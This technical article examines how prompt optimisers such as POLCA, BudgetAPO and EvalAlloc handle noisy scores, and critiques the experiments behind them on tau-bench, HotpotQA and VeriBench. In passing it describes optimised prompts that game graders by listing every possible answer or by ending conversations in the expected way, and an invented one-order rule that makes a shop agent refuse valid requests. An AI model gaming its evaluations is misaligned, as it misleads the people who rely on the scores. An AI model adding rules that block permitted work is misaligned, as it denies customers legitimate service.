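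The spacing limits the size of the pool. The convergence theorem of Ren and colleagues relies on such a limit, since it lets the optimiser eventually measure every candidate often enough. In practice, however, the limit is too high to guarantee much. On a line one unit long, at most ten points can all be more than 0.1 apart, but more than a hundred fit into a unit square, and the number multiplies with every further dimension. Embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, so the maximum is astronomically large. In a real search, the filter keeps the pool small only to the extent that the language model generates candidates close to earlier ones.

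### Choosing the distance threshold

When ε is zero, the filter discards only exact copies, so the pool grows almost as fast as the language model can write new candidates. A larger ε leaves more trials for each candidate but discards more rewrites untested, including some that are better than anything in the pool. Ren and colleagues used 0.1 for question-answering prompts and 0.02 for Lean programs and GPU code.

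The loss from discarding a rewrite depends on how quickly scores change with distance. If the true scores of two candidates never differ by more than L times the distance between their embeddings, then every discarded rewrite is at most L × ε better than a candidate already in the pool. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.1. Ren and colleagues assume, less formally, that similar programs are likely to earn similar rewards.

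Code can easily violate this assumption. A Lean program that lacks one symbol may fail to compile and score zero, even though the corrected program is almost identical as text. If the distance between the two is no more than ε, the filter discards the correction without running it. Prompts are less sensitive to small changes, but adding the line about collecting every item before an exchange to a list of a dozen rules might determine whether the agent resolves a whole class of requests.

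Ren and colleagues trained five simple regression models to predict from a prompt's embedding whether the shop agent would succeed. They then chose prompts by the highest, average or lowest of the five predictions. None of these methods did as well as picking the prompt with the highest measured mean. Ren and colleagues suggest that a prompt's score is hard to predict without information about the task. The filter assumes only that prompts with very similar embeddings perform alike, so this result neither refutes nor supports its assumption.

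The filter also makes an unlucky first score more harmful. Because the filter ignores scores, a noisy evaluation can't keep a new idea out of the pool, but a stored candidate blocks similar rewrites however low its mean is. Suppose prompt A has a true success rate of 0.5 but is stuck at three successes out of ten, and the language model later writes a close variant with the same true rate. The filter discards the variant because it resembles A. If the variant had been kept and tried ten times, it would have had an 83% chance of getting more than three successes. POLCA does not measure A again when a near-copy arrives, though doing so would give the idea a second chance without enlarging the pool.

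## Choosing which candidates to measure again

Each trial an optimiser uses on an old candidate leaves one fewer for new candidates. Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, propose a rule for such choices and try it on prompt optimisation, among other tasks. Under this rule, a measurement is worth taking if the expected improvement in the final decision exceeds its cost.

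Suppose an engineer knows that prompt X resolves 45% of the shop's requests, and thinks that prompt Y is equally likely to resolve 30% or 50%. Y's expected rate is 40%, so X is the better choice for now. Testing Y once or twice can't change that choice, because even two successes would raise Y's expected rate only to 44.7%. Ten trials of Y would raise the expected rate of the chosen prompt by 0.6 percentage points, and 100 trials by 2.3. An optimiser that judges each trial on its own would therefore never test Y, even if 100 trials were well worth running. Dutta and colleagues also note that the best next measurement may not be part of the best overall plan.

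The optimisers below use simpler rules instead of calculating the value of each measurement. The rules differ mainly in when to run the extra trials and on which candidates.

### A bonus for uncertain candidates

A search that ranks prompts by running mean may never return to a good prompt with unlucky first scores. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule reduces this risk by adding a bonus to each mean, which is larger for candidates with fewer trials. In their theoretical analysis of POLCA, Ren and colleagues use

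UCB(c) = mean(c) + 2σ × √(log n / T),

where T is the number of trials that candidate c has had, n is the planned number of steps in the search, and σ measures the noise in a single score. For scores between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 is always large enough. With n = 1,000, the bonus is then about 0.83 after 10 trials and 0.26 after 100.

In the previous section's example, prompt A is truly better than prompt B but resolved only three of its first ten requests, while B resolved seven. Under UCB, A's score is 0.30 + 0.83 = 1.13 and B's is 1.53, so B gets the next trials. If B succeeds at its true rate of 0.4, its mean and bonus both shrink. After about 11 more trials, B's score falls below 1.13 and the optimiser tests A.

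The formula can also favour prompts with few trials too strongly. A prompt that has failed both of its trials scores 1.86, higher than the 1.83 of a prompt that has succeeded in all ten of its trials. With several hundred prompts, the optimiser would use most of a 1,000-trial budget giving each prompt two or three trials.

Ren and colleagues also describe a practical version that replaces 2σ with an adjustable number β, so the engineer can choose the size of the bonus. A smaller bonus wastes fewer trials on weak prompts but takes longer to correct an unlucky score. With β = 0.2, A would get another trial only after about 130 more trials of B.

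### POLCA's convergence theorem

Ren and colleagues prove their main theorem for a simplified version of POLCA. In each step, this version runs one trial of the candidate with the highest UCB score and asks the language model for one rewrite. If the rewrite passes the similarity filter, it gets one trial and joins the pool.

The theorem assumes that true scores lie between 0 and B, that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the engineer knows σ. The filter must limit the pool to N_ε candidates. Finally, whenever the optimiser rewrites a candidate whose true score is B − γ or lower, the language model must have a probability of at least δ of improving the score by more than γ. Then, up to a constant factor,

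E[ trials of candidates with mu ≤ B − γ ] ≤ ( B/(2γδ) + 64σ²N_ε/γ² ) × log n.

Because log n grows much more slowly than n, weak candidates take up a shrinking share of the trials as the search gets longer. The first term is the loss from waiting for the language model to write better candidates, and the second is the loss from telling the candidates apart, which disappears when scores have no noise.

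To prove this, Ren and colleagues divide the range of true scores into bands of width γ/2. After 2 log n/δ trials of candidates in one band, the language model has almost certainly written a candidate that is better by more than γ, since the chance that it has not is at most (1 − δ)^(2 log n/δ), which is no more than 1/n². Once a weak candidate has had a further 64σ² log n/γ² trials after that, its bonus is at most γ/4 and its mean is very unlikely to be more than γ/4 too high, so its UCB score is less than γ/2 above its true score. The better candidate's true score is higher than this UCB score, and its own UCB score is very likely to stay above its true score, so the weak candidate gets no more trials. Summing over all bands gives the first term, and summing over all candidates gives the second.

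The noise term is too large to be useful for the shop agent. With σ = 0.5, a quality gap γ of 0.1 and n = 1,000, it allows 64 × 0.25/0.01 × 6.9, or about 11,000 trials per candidate. That is more than the 1,000 steps in the whole search, so the theorem places no limit on how many trials the search wastes. Even with only ten candidates in the pool, the bound would fall below the total number of steps only in searches longer than about 195,000 steps. The first term is much smaller, at about 170 trials for the whole search if B = 1 and δ = 0.2.

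The theorem describes a worst case, and real searches may need far fewer trials. With about 200 independent trials each, two prompts whose true rates differ by 0.1 would typically be two standard errors apart. The bound is also much lower when the evaluator is less noisy. If the only noise comes from an LLM judge whose grades have a σ of 0.05, the noise term falls to about 110 trials per candidate.

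Ren and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer may not know the noise level and that their assumption about the language model may be unrealistic. That assumption requires the chance of a large improvement to stay above δ until the score is nearly perfect, but Hu and Tang found that improvements became rare after the first rewrite. The proof also requires the better candidate to be in the pool, but the assumption guarantees only that the language model writes it. The filter could discard it for being too similar to a stored candidate.

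The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the returned candidate is good. It limits how often the optimiser tests weak candidates, but POLCA returns the candidate with the highest mean, which could be a new one that got a lucky score in its only trial. The guarantee doesn't apply to Ren and colleagues' experiments, which rank candidates by plain means and test several in each round.

Their second theorem, which is behind the earlier comparison with sequential revision, assumes noise-free scores, so it has no bearing on re-measurement.

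### Finding the best prompt in a fixed pool

UCB was designed to keep the total reward high while learning, not to choose one prompt at the end of a search. The usual measure of failure is regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option. An engineer who runs trials only to choose a prompt doesn't care how many of the trials succeed. The aim is to find the best option with as little error as possible, which bandit researchers call best-arm identification.

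*Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to prompts. Its framework, TRIPLE, takes a pool of prompts and a fixed number of calls to the language model. One of its methods, successive halving (also called sequential halving), divides the calls equally among rounds. Each round tests all remaining prompts equally often, then drops the half with the lower mean scores.

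With 30 prompts and 150 calls, the optimiser runs five rounds of up to 30 calls each. It tests all 30 prompts once, then 15 prompts twice, eight prompts three times, four prompts seven times and two prompts 15 times. The two finalists are each tested 28 times in total, whereas an even split would have tested every prompt five times.

The early rounds can eliminate the best prompt because they use so few trials. Suppose one prompt has a true rate of 0.5 and the other 29 have a rate of 0.4. If the optimiser breaks ties at random, the best prompt has only about a 60% chance of surviving the first round. Successive halving takes this risk to leave more calls for the remaining prompts. TRIPLE also includes a method called continuous rejection, which can drop a prompt after any trial instead of waiting for the end of a round.

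Shi and colleagues tested these methods on 12 language tasks, choosing tasks on which the prompts were neither all useless nor all nearly perfect. With 30 prompts and 150 calls, successive halving chose prompts that were on average 15% more accurate than those from an even split, for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Its prompts were 5 to 6% more accurate than UCB's. The advantage over an even split shrank as the budget grew, and at 30 calls per prompt all the methods did about equally well.

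TRIPLE's selection methods also helped in a search that generated new prompts as it ran. Shi and colleagues ran Pryzant and colleagues' optimiser for three rounds, with ten new prompts and 50 calls per round. Replacing its UCB selection with continuous rejection raised accuracy on nine of the 12 tasks, lowered it on two and left one unchanged. Average accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.69, although results varied widely between runs.

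When there are too few calls to test every prompt even once, TRIPLE uses embeddings to share information between similar prompts. One version first looks for the best cluster of prompts and then for the best prompt within it. Another trains a model to predict scores from embeddings. With 150 prompts and 100 calls, both did better than two earlier methods that also use embeddings.

This seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding that predictions from embeddings were no better than measured means for choosing the shop agent's instructions. Predictions are probably most useful when a prompt has had at most one trial, because there is then little measured data to go on. The tasks also differ, and a short question-answering prompt may be easier to judge from its text than a list of rules for an agent.

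*Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning* (2025) extends the idea of dropping candidates in stages. Its algorithm chooses a prompt together with the amount of computation to spend on each answer, because the best prompt can depend on that amount. The algorithm has a guarantee on its probability of error for a limited budget.

### Racing

Successive halving drops half of the candidates on a fixed schedule, whether or not the evidence against them is strong. In racing, all candidates attempt the same blocks of tasks, and after each block the optimiser drops only those that a statistical test finds to be clearly worse than their rivals. *CAPO* (2025) uses racing in an evolutionary search that combines and alters existing prompts. Acceptance tests such as the one in *PACE* apply a similar idea to a single incumbent and its challenger.

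A race saves the most trials when some candidates are much worse than the best. Suppose the optimiser drops a prompt once it is two standard errors behind the leader. A prompt with a true success rate of 0.1 would typically fall that far behind one with a rate of 0.5 after about nine independent trials each. A prompt with a rate of 0.4 would need about 200. If several close rivals remain, the race can use up the budget without producing a winner, though the choice between them matters less.

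Frequent testing also gives a good candidate more chances to fail by bad luck. A threshold strict enough for one test is too lenient when the test is repeated after every block, so a race needs a stricter one.

### Setting the number of tasks before the search

*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BudgetAPO, a method designed for budgets of a few hundred calls. BudgetAPO estimates the noise at the start and uses the estimate to decide how many tasks each candidate should attempt. It does not measure candidates again during the search.

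The optimiser first runs the starting prompt on 16 tasks and calculates the standard deviation of the scores, σ̂. It then chooses the number of tasks s that would give each average score a standard error of 0.1:

s = (σ̂ / 0.1)², rounded and kept between 10 and 30.

For the shop agent with a true rate of 0.4, σ̂ would be about 0.49 and s would be 24. The optimiser draws these tasks once, scores the starting prompt again on them, and uses them for the rest of the search. In each round, the language model produces two rewrites, and a rewrite replaces the incumbent if it scores higher on the same tasks.

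More tasks per candidate mean fewer rounds. With k rewrites per round and a budget of 250 calls, the number of rounds is

rounds = (250 − 16 − s) / (k × s), rounded down.

With two rewrites per round, the optimiser can afford 11 rounds with ten tasks per candidate but only four with 25.

Liu and colleagues also calculate how reliable one comparison is. If a rewrite is truly better by Δ, and the difference between the two prompts' scores on one task has variance v, then the probability of wrongly rejecting it on s independent tasks is at most

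exp( −s × Δ² / (2v + 4Δ/3) ).

For the improved shop agent from earlier, Δ is 0.2 and v is 0.30 when both agents attempt the same tasks. Under this formula, it takes 65 tasks to guarantee an error of at most 5%, more than twice BudgetAPO's upper limit. But the formula is conservative, and a normal approximation suggests that about 20 tasks are enough. For an improvement of 0.1 with the same v, the approximation gives about 80 tasks.

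The initial noise estimate can be wrong if the starting prompt is very bad. A prompt that succeeds on 5% of pass-or-fail tasks has a 44% chance of failing all 16 tasks used for the estimate. The measured noise is then zero, and the optimiser uses only ten tasks per candidate for the whole search, even though later prompts with a success rate near 50% would have much noisier scores.

Liu and colleagues compared BudgetAPO with five other optimisers on seven benchmarks and five language models, with three runs of each combination and 250 calls per run. On held-out tasks, BudgetAPO's prompts averaged 63.5%, against 61.5% for the best of the others, 59.9% for GEPA and 59.0% for the starting prompt. GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of runs. It normally begins by scoring that prompt on the validation set, which took up to 300 calls in these experiments and could exhaust the budget.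 The comparison therefore shows that GEPA is poorly suited to small budgets, but gives little evidence of how well it handles noise.

A more direct test of the number of tasks, on one of the five models, replaced the adaptive number with a fixed 20. The average score fell from 71.6% to 69.8%. About two thirds of that loss came from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, where the score fell from 74.3% to 66.1%. The adaptive rule had chosen the minimum of ten tasks in all three HotpotQA runs, which allowed 11 rounds instead of five, so the gain seems to have come from measuring each prompt less and trying more prompts. On SuperGPQA, the noisiest benchmark, the adaptive rule scored slightly lower than the fixed 20, at 60.5% compared with 61.2%. It used about 23 tasks there on average across the five models.

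Liu and colleagues also tried drawing new tasks in every round and scoring the incumbent again on them. The average fell to 70.2%. Rescoring the incumbent uses half as many calls as scoring the two rewrites, so this version could run fewer rounds within the budget. The result suggests that re-measurement may not be worth the extra calls when the budget is only 250. It does not show that frozen scores are more accurate, and an incumbent that scores too high by luck keeps that score for the rest of a BudgetAPO run.

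### Rough scores first, careful scores at the end

A search needs more precise scores for its final choice than for choosing parents, because a wrong final choice does more harm. EvalAlloc, by Luo and colleagues, therefore uses rough scores during the search and measures the finalists carefully afterwards.

In the EvalAlloc experiments, a language model proposes 80 versions of a program that organises an agent's work, and there are 300 tasks for scoring them. EvalAlloc tests the first ten working programs on all 300 tasks. It then identifies the 54 most informative tasks, on which some programs succeed and others fail. Every later program attempts these 54 tasks and six others, and a statistical model estimates its score on all 300 from the results. If all 80 programs work, this takes 10 × 300 + 70 × 60 = 7,200 runs, or 30% of the 24,000 that full evaluation would need.

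After the search, EvalAlloc applies successive halving to all working programs. It scores them on 30 tasks and keeps the best 30, then keeps 15 after 60 tasks and eight after 120. The last eight attempt all 300 tasks, and the highest score wins. EvalAlloc reuses results from the search, so it runs only the tasks that a finalist has not yet attempted.

Luo and colleagues tested this with two program-search systems, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, on four benchmarks with three runs each. The table shows average scores on held-out tasks and the amount of evaluation used, as a percentage of the amount needed to test every proposal on all 300 tasks. Full evaluation can use less than 100% because some proposals did not work and added nothing to the total.

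| Evaluation method | ShinkaEvolve score | Cost | AdaEvolve score | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No scores, return the last working program | 0.504 | 0% | 0.591 | 0% |
| No scores during the search, successive halving at the end | 0.678 | 22% | 0.640 | 23% |
| Random half of the tasks for each program | 0.691 | 42% | 0.689 | 49% |
| All 300 tasks for every program | 0.697 | 84% | 0.709 | 99% |
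| EvalAlloc | 0.708 | 44% | 0.723 | 46% |

EvalAlloc did at least as well as full evaluation with about half as many runs. Its small lead could be due to chance, since both methods' scores on a single benchmark had standard deviations of up to 0.09 between runs. With ShinkaEvolve, EvalAlloc saved a smaller share of tokens than of runs, using 65% as many tokens as full evaluation. Strong programs and informative tasks tend to need more tokens per run.

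The clearest evidence for measuring finalists again comes from a comparison that reused the ShinkaEvolve searches. When Luo and colleagues skipped the final stage and returned the program with the highest estimated score, the average fell from 0.708 to 0.691, and scores fell on all four benchmarks. The final stage added about 16 percentage points to the cost. Replacing the informative tasks with random ones lowered the average further, to 0.679, but this required new searches, so chance differences between searches may have contributed.

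EvalAlloc mainly reduces the error from using too few tasks. The agent ran at temperature 0 and attempted each task once, and EvalAlloc stored the result. If a program succeeded on a task by luck, the final stage would reuse that success rather than test it again. For an agent whose results vary a lot between runs, the finalists should also repeat tasks they have already attempted.

### Prompts in use and judges that compare pairs

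The methods above assume that the engineer can finish testing before users see the prompt. Fang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Online Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Regret Guarantees under Noisy Feedback*, consider a prompt that must keep improving as new tasks arrive. Performance during the search then matters, so regret is a suitable measure of success.

Fang and colleagues' method, AOZPT, uses zeroth-order optimisation, which makes small changes and uses the resulting scores to estimate which direction leads to improvement, without access to the inside of the model. These estimates are very noisy because the model's outputs vary and each estimate uses few scores, so AOZPT adjusts for how uncertain they are. Fang and colleagues prove that its regret can grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero. When a problem has many separate peaks,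 as this one does, such a guarantee usually means that the search approaches a point that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best prompt overall. In their experiments, AOZPT did better than existing methods and was more stable.

When no correct answers are available, an LLM judge can compare two prompts' outputs. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2026) fixes the number of comparisons and uses a bandit method to choose the most informative pairs. During the search, it also adds variants of the leading prompts and removes weak ones. On two benchmarks, it found better prompts than other methods that work without correct answers.

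### Matching the method to the search

The best use of extra trials depends on whether the search is still producing candidates. In a fixed pool, a trial is useful only if it helps identify the winner, so successive halving or racing should work better than a rule that keeps testing the leader. In a continuing search, a trial of the leader also produces a transcript for the next rewrite. Some trials that would be wasted in best-arm identification therefore help POLCA write better candidates.

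| Situation | Suitable method | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The search continues, many trials are affordable and the noise level is known | UCB with a modest bonus | A large pool spreads the trials thinly |
| The pool and the budget are fixed | Successive halving | A good candidate may drop out after one or two trials |
| The pool is fixed and trials are cheap | Racing | Close rivals may need hundreds of trials |
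| The noise level is unknown and only a few hundred calls are affordable | BudgetAPO | A lucky incumbent keeps its score |
| Trials are costly and the search will produce dozens of candidates | EvalAlloc | The first ten candidates need full evaluation |
| The prompt is already in use | AOZPT | Users are exposed to prompts that are still changing |

An engineer can also combine these methods. POLCA could rank candidates by their running means during the search and then apply successive halving before returning one, although the published version has no such final stage. Suppose the shop agent's search has a budget of 2,000 conversations and reserves 400 for 16 finalists. In four rounds, the optimiser could test 16 candidates 6 times each, then 8 candidates 12 times, 4 candidates 25 times and 2 candidates 50 times. The last two would each have 93 new trials, so a prompt that entered the pool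 late with two lucky successes would be unlikely to win.

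## What the tau-bench and VeriBench experiments show

Ren and colleagues tested POLCA on four benchmarks and report that it beat the other optimisers on all of them. On tau-bench and HotpotQA, a set of questions about short texts, scores vary because the optimiser samples tasks and the language model behaves differently from run to run. On VeriBench, which asks for Lean translations of Python programs, the variation comes from an LLM judge, and they also ran a version without the judge. On KernelBench, which asks for fast code for graphics chips, they found the noise negligible. If re-measurement explains POLCA's lead, it should shrink or disappear where scores don't vary.

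### How tau-bench grades the shop agent

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a simulated shop and a simulated airline. The shop has 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks. Its agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. Each task gives the simulated customer an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The model playing her improvises the wording, so no two conversations are the same, but the instruction should allow only one correct final state of the database.

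The reward is the product of two checks:

r = r_action × r_output.

The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the expected one exactly. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required text. For this customer, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else, and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64. If it omits just one of the figures, it scores zero. Yao and colleagues note that a reward of 1 doesn't guarantee good service, since the agent may have broken the shop's policy by making the return without asking the customer to confirm it.

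On tau-bench, GPT-4o resolved about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but only about 25% in all eight attempts. The second figure would also be 61% if repeated attempts at a task always had the same result, and about 2% if every task had an independent 61% chance of success on each attempt. Chance therefore affects many individual runs, and some tasks are also much harder than others.

### Ten training tasks and 105 others

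Ren and colleagues used the first ten retail tasks for optimisation. Gemini 2.0 Flash played both the agent and the customer, and also wrote the new instructions. GEPA compared each rewrite with its parent on two tasks and scored the accepted ones once on all ten, while OpenEvolve scored every new version once on all ten. Ren and colleagues ran each optimiser six times with different random seeds, then tested the resulting instructions by running them ten times on each task.

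The table shows the share of conversations in which the agent succeeded. (The text of the paper mentions 145 held-out tasks, but the retail domain has only 115 tasks in total.)

| Tasks | Original instructions | OpenEvolve | GEPA | POLCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 10 | 0.348 | 0.373 | 0.557 | 0.575 |
| Other 105 | 0.392 | 0.422 | 0.417 | 0.425 |
| All 115 | 0.389 | 0.418 | 0.429 | 0.439 |

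Ren and colleagues describe POLCA's result as a 13% improvement, which is the relative gain over all 115 tasks, including the ten that the optimiser trained on. On the 105 held-out tasks, POLCA's relative gain is 8%, or 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for GEPA and 3.0 for OpenEvolve.

POLCA's lead over OpenEvolve on held-out tasks is 0.003, or about three conversations in 1,050. If the variance within tasks is 0.15, as in the earlier shop agent example, and each method's score comes from ten runs on each of the 105 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two methods is √(2 × 0.15/1,050) = 0.017, more than five times the lead. Reducing it to half the lead would take about 133,000 conversations per method. This calculation includes only the noise from runs, and the choice of tasks and randomness in each search add more. The held-out scores therefore give no reason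 to prefer POLCA to OpenEvolve or GEPA.

The gain over the original instructions is more credible, at about two standard errors. All three optimisers improved by similar amounts, but these gains are not independent evidence because each is measured against the same score for the original instructions. If that score was low by chance, all three gains are too large.

POLCA and GEPA improved much more on the ten training tasks than on the held-out tasks. POLCA gained 0.227 on the training tasks and 0.033 on the held-out tasks, so its overstatement is 0.194. GEPA's is 0.184. Lucky conversations during the search can't explain this, because the retests used new conversations. The instructions did work better on the ten training tasks, but most of the benefit didn't carry over to other tasks.

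One set of instructions that POLCA produced suggests why. Its first rule limits a customer to modifying or exchanging one order per conversation. Yao and colleagues describe the policy as allowing one modification or exchange per order, so a customer may change several orders. The rule could help the agent with some of the ten training tasks but make it refuse valid requests from other customers.

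### Which instructions the table describes

Ren and colleagues write that they evaluated "the best generated prompt" on the full set of tasks. They don't say whether this means the best prompt from each of the six runs or the single best prompt across all six runs.

The table probably averages six prompts per method, one from each optimisation run. Testing one prompt ten times on each of ten tasks gives 100 results, so its score would be a whole percentage, such as 0.57. None of the four scores on the first ten tasks is a whole percentage, but all four are possible averages of 600 results: 209/600, 224/600, 334/600 and 345/600. Extra trials of a single prompt could also produce these scores.

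With six prompts per method, run noise alone gives a held-out difference a standard error of 0.007, still more than twice POLCA's lead over OpenEvolve. The table also doesn't show how much the six searches differed. If Ren and colleagues instead chose the best of six runs by its score on the ten tasks, that score would be somewhat inflated by the winner's curse, and the table would describe an unusually good run rather than a typical one.

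The optimisers also chose their final prompts in different ways. POLCA returned the prompt with the highest running mean, and OpenEvolve returned the one with the highest single pass rate. Ren and colleagues tried two rules for GEPA. One chose the prompt that had the top score on the most tasks, and the other drew a prompt at random, favouring those with the top score on more tasks. The table has one column for GEPA and doesn't specify which rule produced the results. A random draw would put GEPA at a disadvantage, because it isn't designed to return the best prompt.

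The charts of progress during the search need similar care because they show the highest score reached so far, averaged over the runs. Ren and colleagues call a retest on the ten tasks nearly deterministic, but an average score over 100 conversations, with a variance of 0.15 per conversation, has a standard error of about 0.04. If the charts take the highest of many such retests, every curve will be somewhat too high.

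### Do frozen scores explain the gap?

Ren and colleagues attribute the weaker results of GEPA and OpenEvolve to scoring each candidate once and never updating the result. OpenEvolve's score on the training tasks fits this explanation. It runs each version once on ten tasks, so run-to-run noise gives the score a standard error of about 0.12, and the top scorer among many versions could easily be an ordinary one. OpenEvolve scored 0.373 on retesting, barely above the original 0.348.

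But GEPA also freezes its scores after one run on the same ten tasks, and it reached 0.557. The scores of the two frozen-score methods differ by 0.184, about ten times the gap between GEPA and POLCA, so freezing alone can't explain the difference. The two methods also use different parents and give the language model different information. GEPA's preliminary comparison on two tasks may filter out some bad rewrites, though two tasks are too few to do so reliably.

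The 0.018 difference between POLCA and GEPA is too small to be informative, because its standard error from run noise is 0.022 even with 600 conversations per method.

### Errors in tau-bench's own scores

More runs can't correct a faulty grading rule, and researchers have found several faults in tau-bench. Some tasks require no change to the database and no particular text, so an agent can pass them by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of airline tasks and 6.0% of retail tasks. An agent that outputs all the data passes 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks. Ren and colleagues used the retail tasks, which are much less exposed to this problem.

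Another fault is that tau-bench calculates a reward only if the conversation formally ends, which happens when the simulated customer sends a stop signal or the agent uses a tool such as a transfer to a human. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a public leaderboard that ran two kinds of agent on the airline tasks. One agent, built for general use, often ended its conversations in another way, so the grader scored only 51% of them, and the leaderboard counted the rest as failures. When Liu graded the unscored conversations by the benchmark's rule, the agent's accuracy on 41 tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed its 13-point gap to an agent written for the benchmark.

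The grader scored 98% of the conversations held by the agent written for tau-bench. Ren and colleagues used that agent, so missing grades probably had little effect on their results. An optimiser could still exploit the rule by writing instructions that make conversations end in the expected way, which would raise the score without improving service.

The expected answers can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task from tau-bench's successor, tau2-bench, in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of the others. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent correctly answered $708. It also made all the expected changes, but it failed because the grader required 1628, a total that included reservations the customer had asked to cancel. In a selection set of ten tasks, one such error would either cap the score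 of correct agents at 0.9 or reward instructions that lead to the wrong answer.

An engineer can look for benchmark errors before starting a search. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gave two language models the transcripts of failed airline runs, the policy and the answer key, and asked them whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Checking ten tasks this way would cost little compared with running hundreds of conversations.

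Newer models do much better on this kind of task than the Gemini 2.0 Flash agent, which started at 39%. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) collected tau2-bench runs by models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models succeeded in 3,134 of 4,029 retail runs (78%). The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks differ, but a stronger agent makes fewer basic mistakes for an optimiser to fix.

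Even the current scores depend on which version of the grader is used. Liu found that an announced correction to tau2-bench's banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth without any new runs.

### HotpotQA

HotpotQA questions require a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. Ren and colleagues used 100 questions, each with ten paragraphs, two or three of them relevant. The optimisers started from the prompt "Answer the question based on the context". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both answered the questions and rewrote the prompt. Ren and colleagues ran each optimiser three times. POLCA had the highest average score in tests that repeated every question five times.

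These tests used the same 100 questions as the search, so they don't show how well the prompts would work on other questions.

POLCA's lead here is also weak evidence for re-measurement, because OpenEvolve's scores were fairly precise even though it never updated them. OpenEvolve tested each new prompt on 20 questions and, if at least half the answers were correct, on all 100. All prompts that reached the second stage were tested on the same questions, so only variation between runs could distort their ranking. POLCA tested its leading prompts on two questions per round, so a prompt would have to stay among them for about 50 rounds to collect 100 results.

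However, POLCA could try many more prompts than OpenEvolve. If the similarity filter accepts every rewrite, POLCA can rerun its parent prompts and test 25 new ones with 100 calls, which is enough for only one full evaluation in OpenEvolve. POLCA may have benefited more from first scores that took few calls than from the accuracy of later ones.

The grading rule could also have shaped the winning prompt. An answer counts as correct if it matches the reference exactly or if one string contains the other. Longer answers have more chances to contain the reference. POLCA's final prompt tells the model to list all valid answers when it can't choose between them, and such a list would be marked correct even if only one item matched the reference.

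### VeriBench and its partly noisy reward

The original *VeriBench* asks a model to turn a Python program into a complete Lean 4 program, with an implementation, unit tests, correctness theorems and formal proofs. Ren and colleagues used the full set of 140 tasks and the easy set of 41. These totals match those in *VeriBench-FTP*, a related theorem-proving benchmark, where 41 of the 140 problems are foundational programming exercises and most of the others are HumanEval problems, classical algorithms or security-related tasks.

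For the 41 easy tasks, the reward had three parts:

reward = 0.3 × compiles + 0.3 × passes unit tests + 0.4 × judge's grade.

The first two terms are 0 or 1. The judge compares the program with a reference solution and gives it 0 to 30 points, which the formula rescales to between 0 and 1. A program must pass each stage to reach the next.

A program that doesn't compile therefore always scores 0, and one that compiles but fails the unit tests always scores 0.3. Only programs that compile and pass the tests have a noisy score, between 0.6 and 1. One point from the judge changes the reward by 0.4/30, or about 0.013. If the judge's grades have a standard deviation of three points, the reward has a standard deviation of 0.04. Noise can change the order of two programs that both pass the tests, but it can't put a failing program above a passing one.

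Re-measuring scores can therefore help the optimiser choose between programs that already compile and pass the tests, but it can't help find such programs. The judge's new comments may also improve the next rewrite, as Ren and colleagues argue, but that benefit comes from the fresh feedback and would remain even if the scores stayed fixed.

Each optimiser worked on each of the 41 tasks separately, with at most 50 compiler calls per task, and Ren and colleagues repeated the experiment three times. POLCA had the highest average score after a given number of parallel steps. Ren and colleagues report the result as curves and do not show how much of the gain came from compilation, unit tests or the judge. Most of POLCA's lead could come from finding working programs sooner and have little to do with noise.

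Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the programs and judged them. If it favours its own style, repeated grades won't correct that.

### The same lead without noise

Ren and colleagues removed the unit tests and the judge, so the reward became 1 for a program that compiles and 0 for one that doesn't. They ran this version on all 140 tasks, again with 50 calls per task and three repeats. "DSPy" here means their sequential search, built with the DSPy library.

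| Optimiser | Share of tasks with a program that compiles |
| --- | --- |
| GEPA | 0.695 ± 0.010 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.738 ± 0.010 |
| DSPy | 0.888 ± 0.023 |
| POLCA | 0.952 ± 0.005 |

POLCA leads DSPy by 0.064, or about nine tasks. If the ± figures are standard errors, that is about 2.7 standard errors, though three repeats give only a rough estimate. POLCA's lead over the other two is far too large to be due to chance.

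POLCA solved the most tasks, but running means can't have contributed to this result. Until a search finds a program that compiles, every stored program has a mean score of zero, and measuring it again gives another zero. The task is solved as soon as one program compiles, so any calls POLCA used to remeasure old programs gave no new information about their scores.

Ren and colleagues offer two explanations for POLCA's success in the experiments without noise. POLCA builds on several programs at once, so one unproductive line of rewrites doesn't stall the search, and its summariser can learn from all the failed programs. Both features were also active in the noisy experiments, so they could explain some or all of POLCA's lead there.

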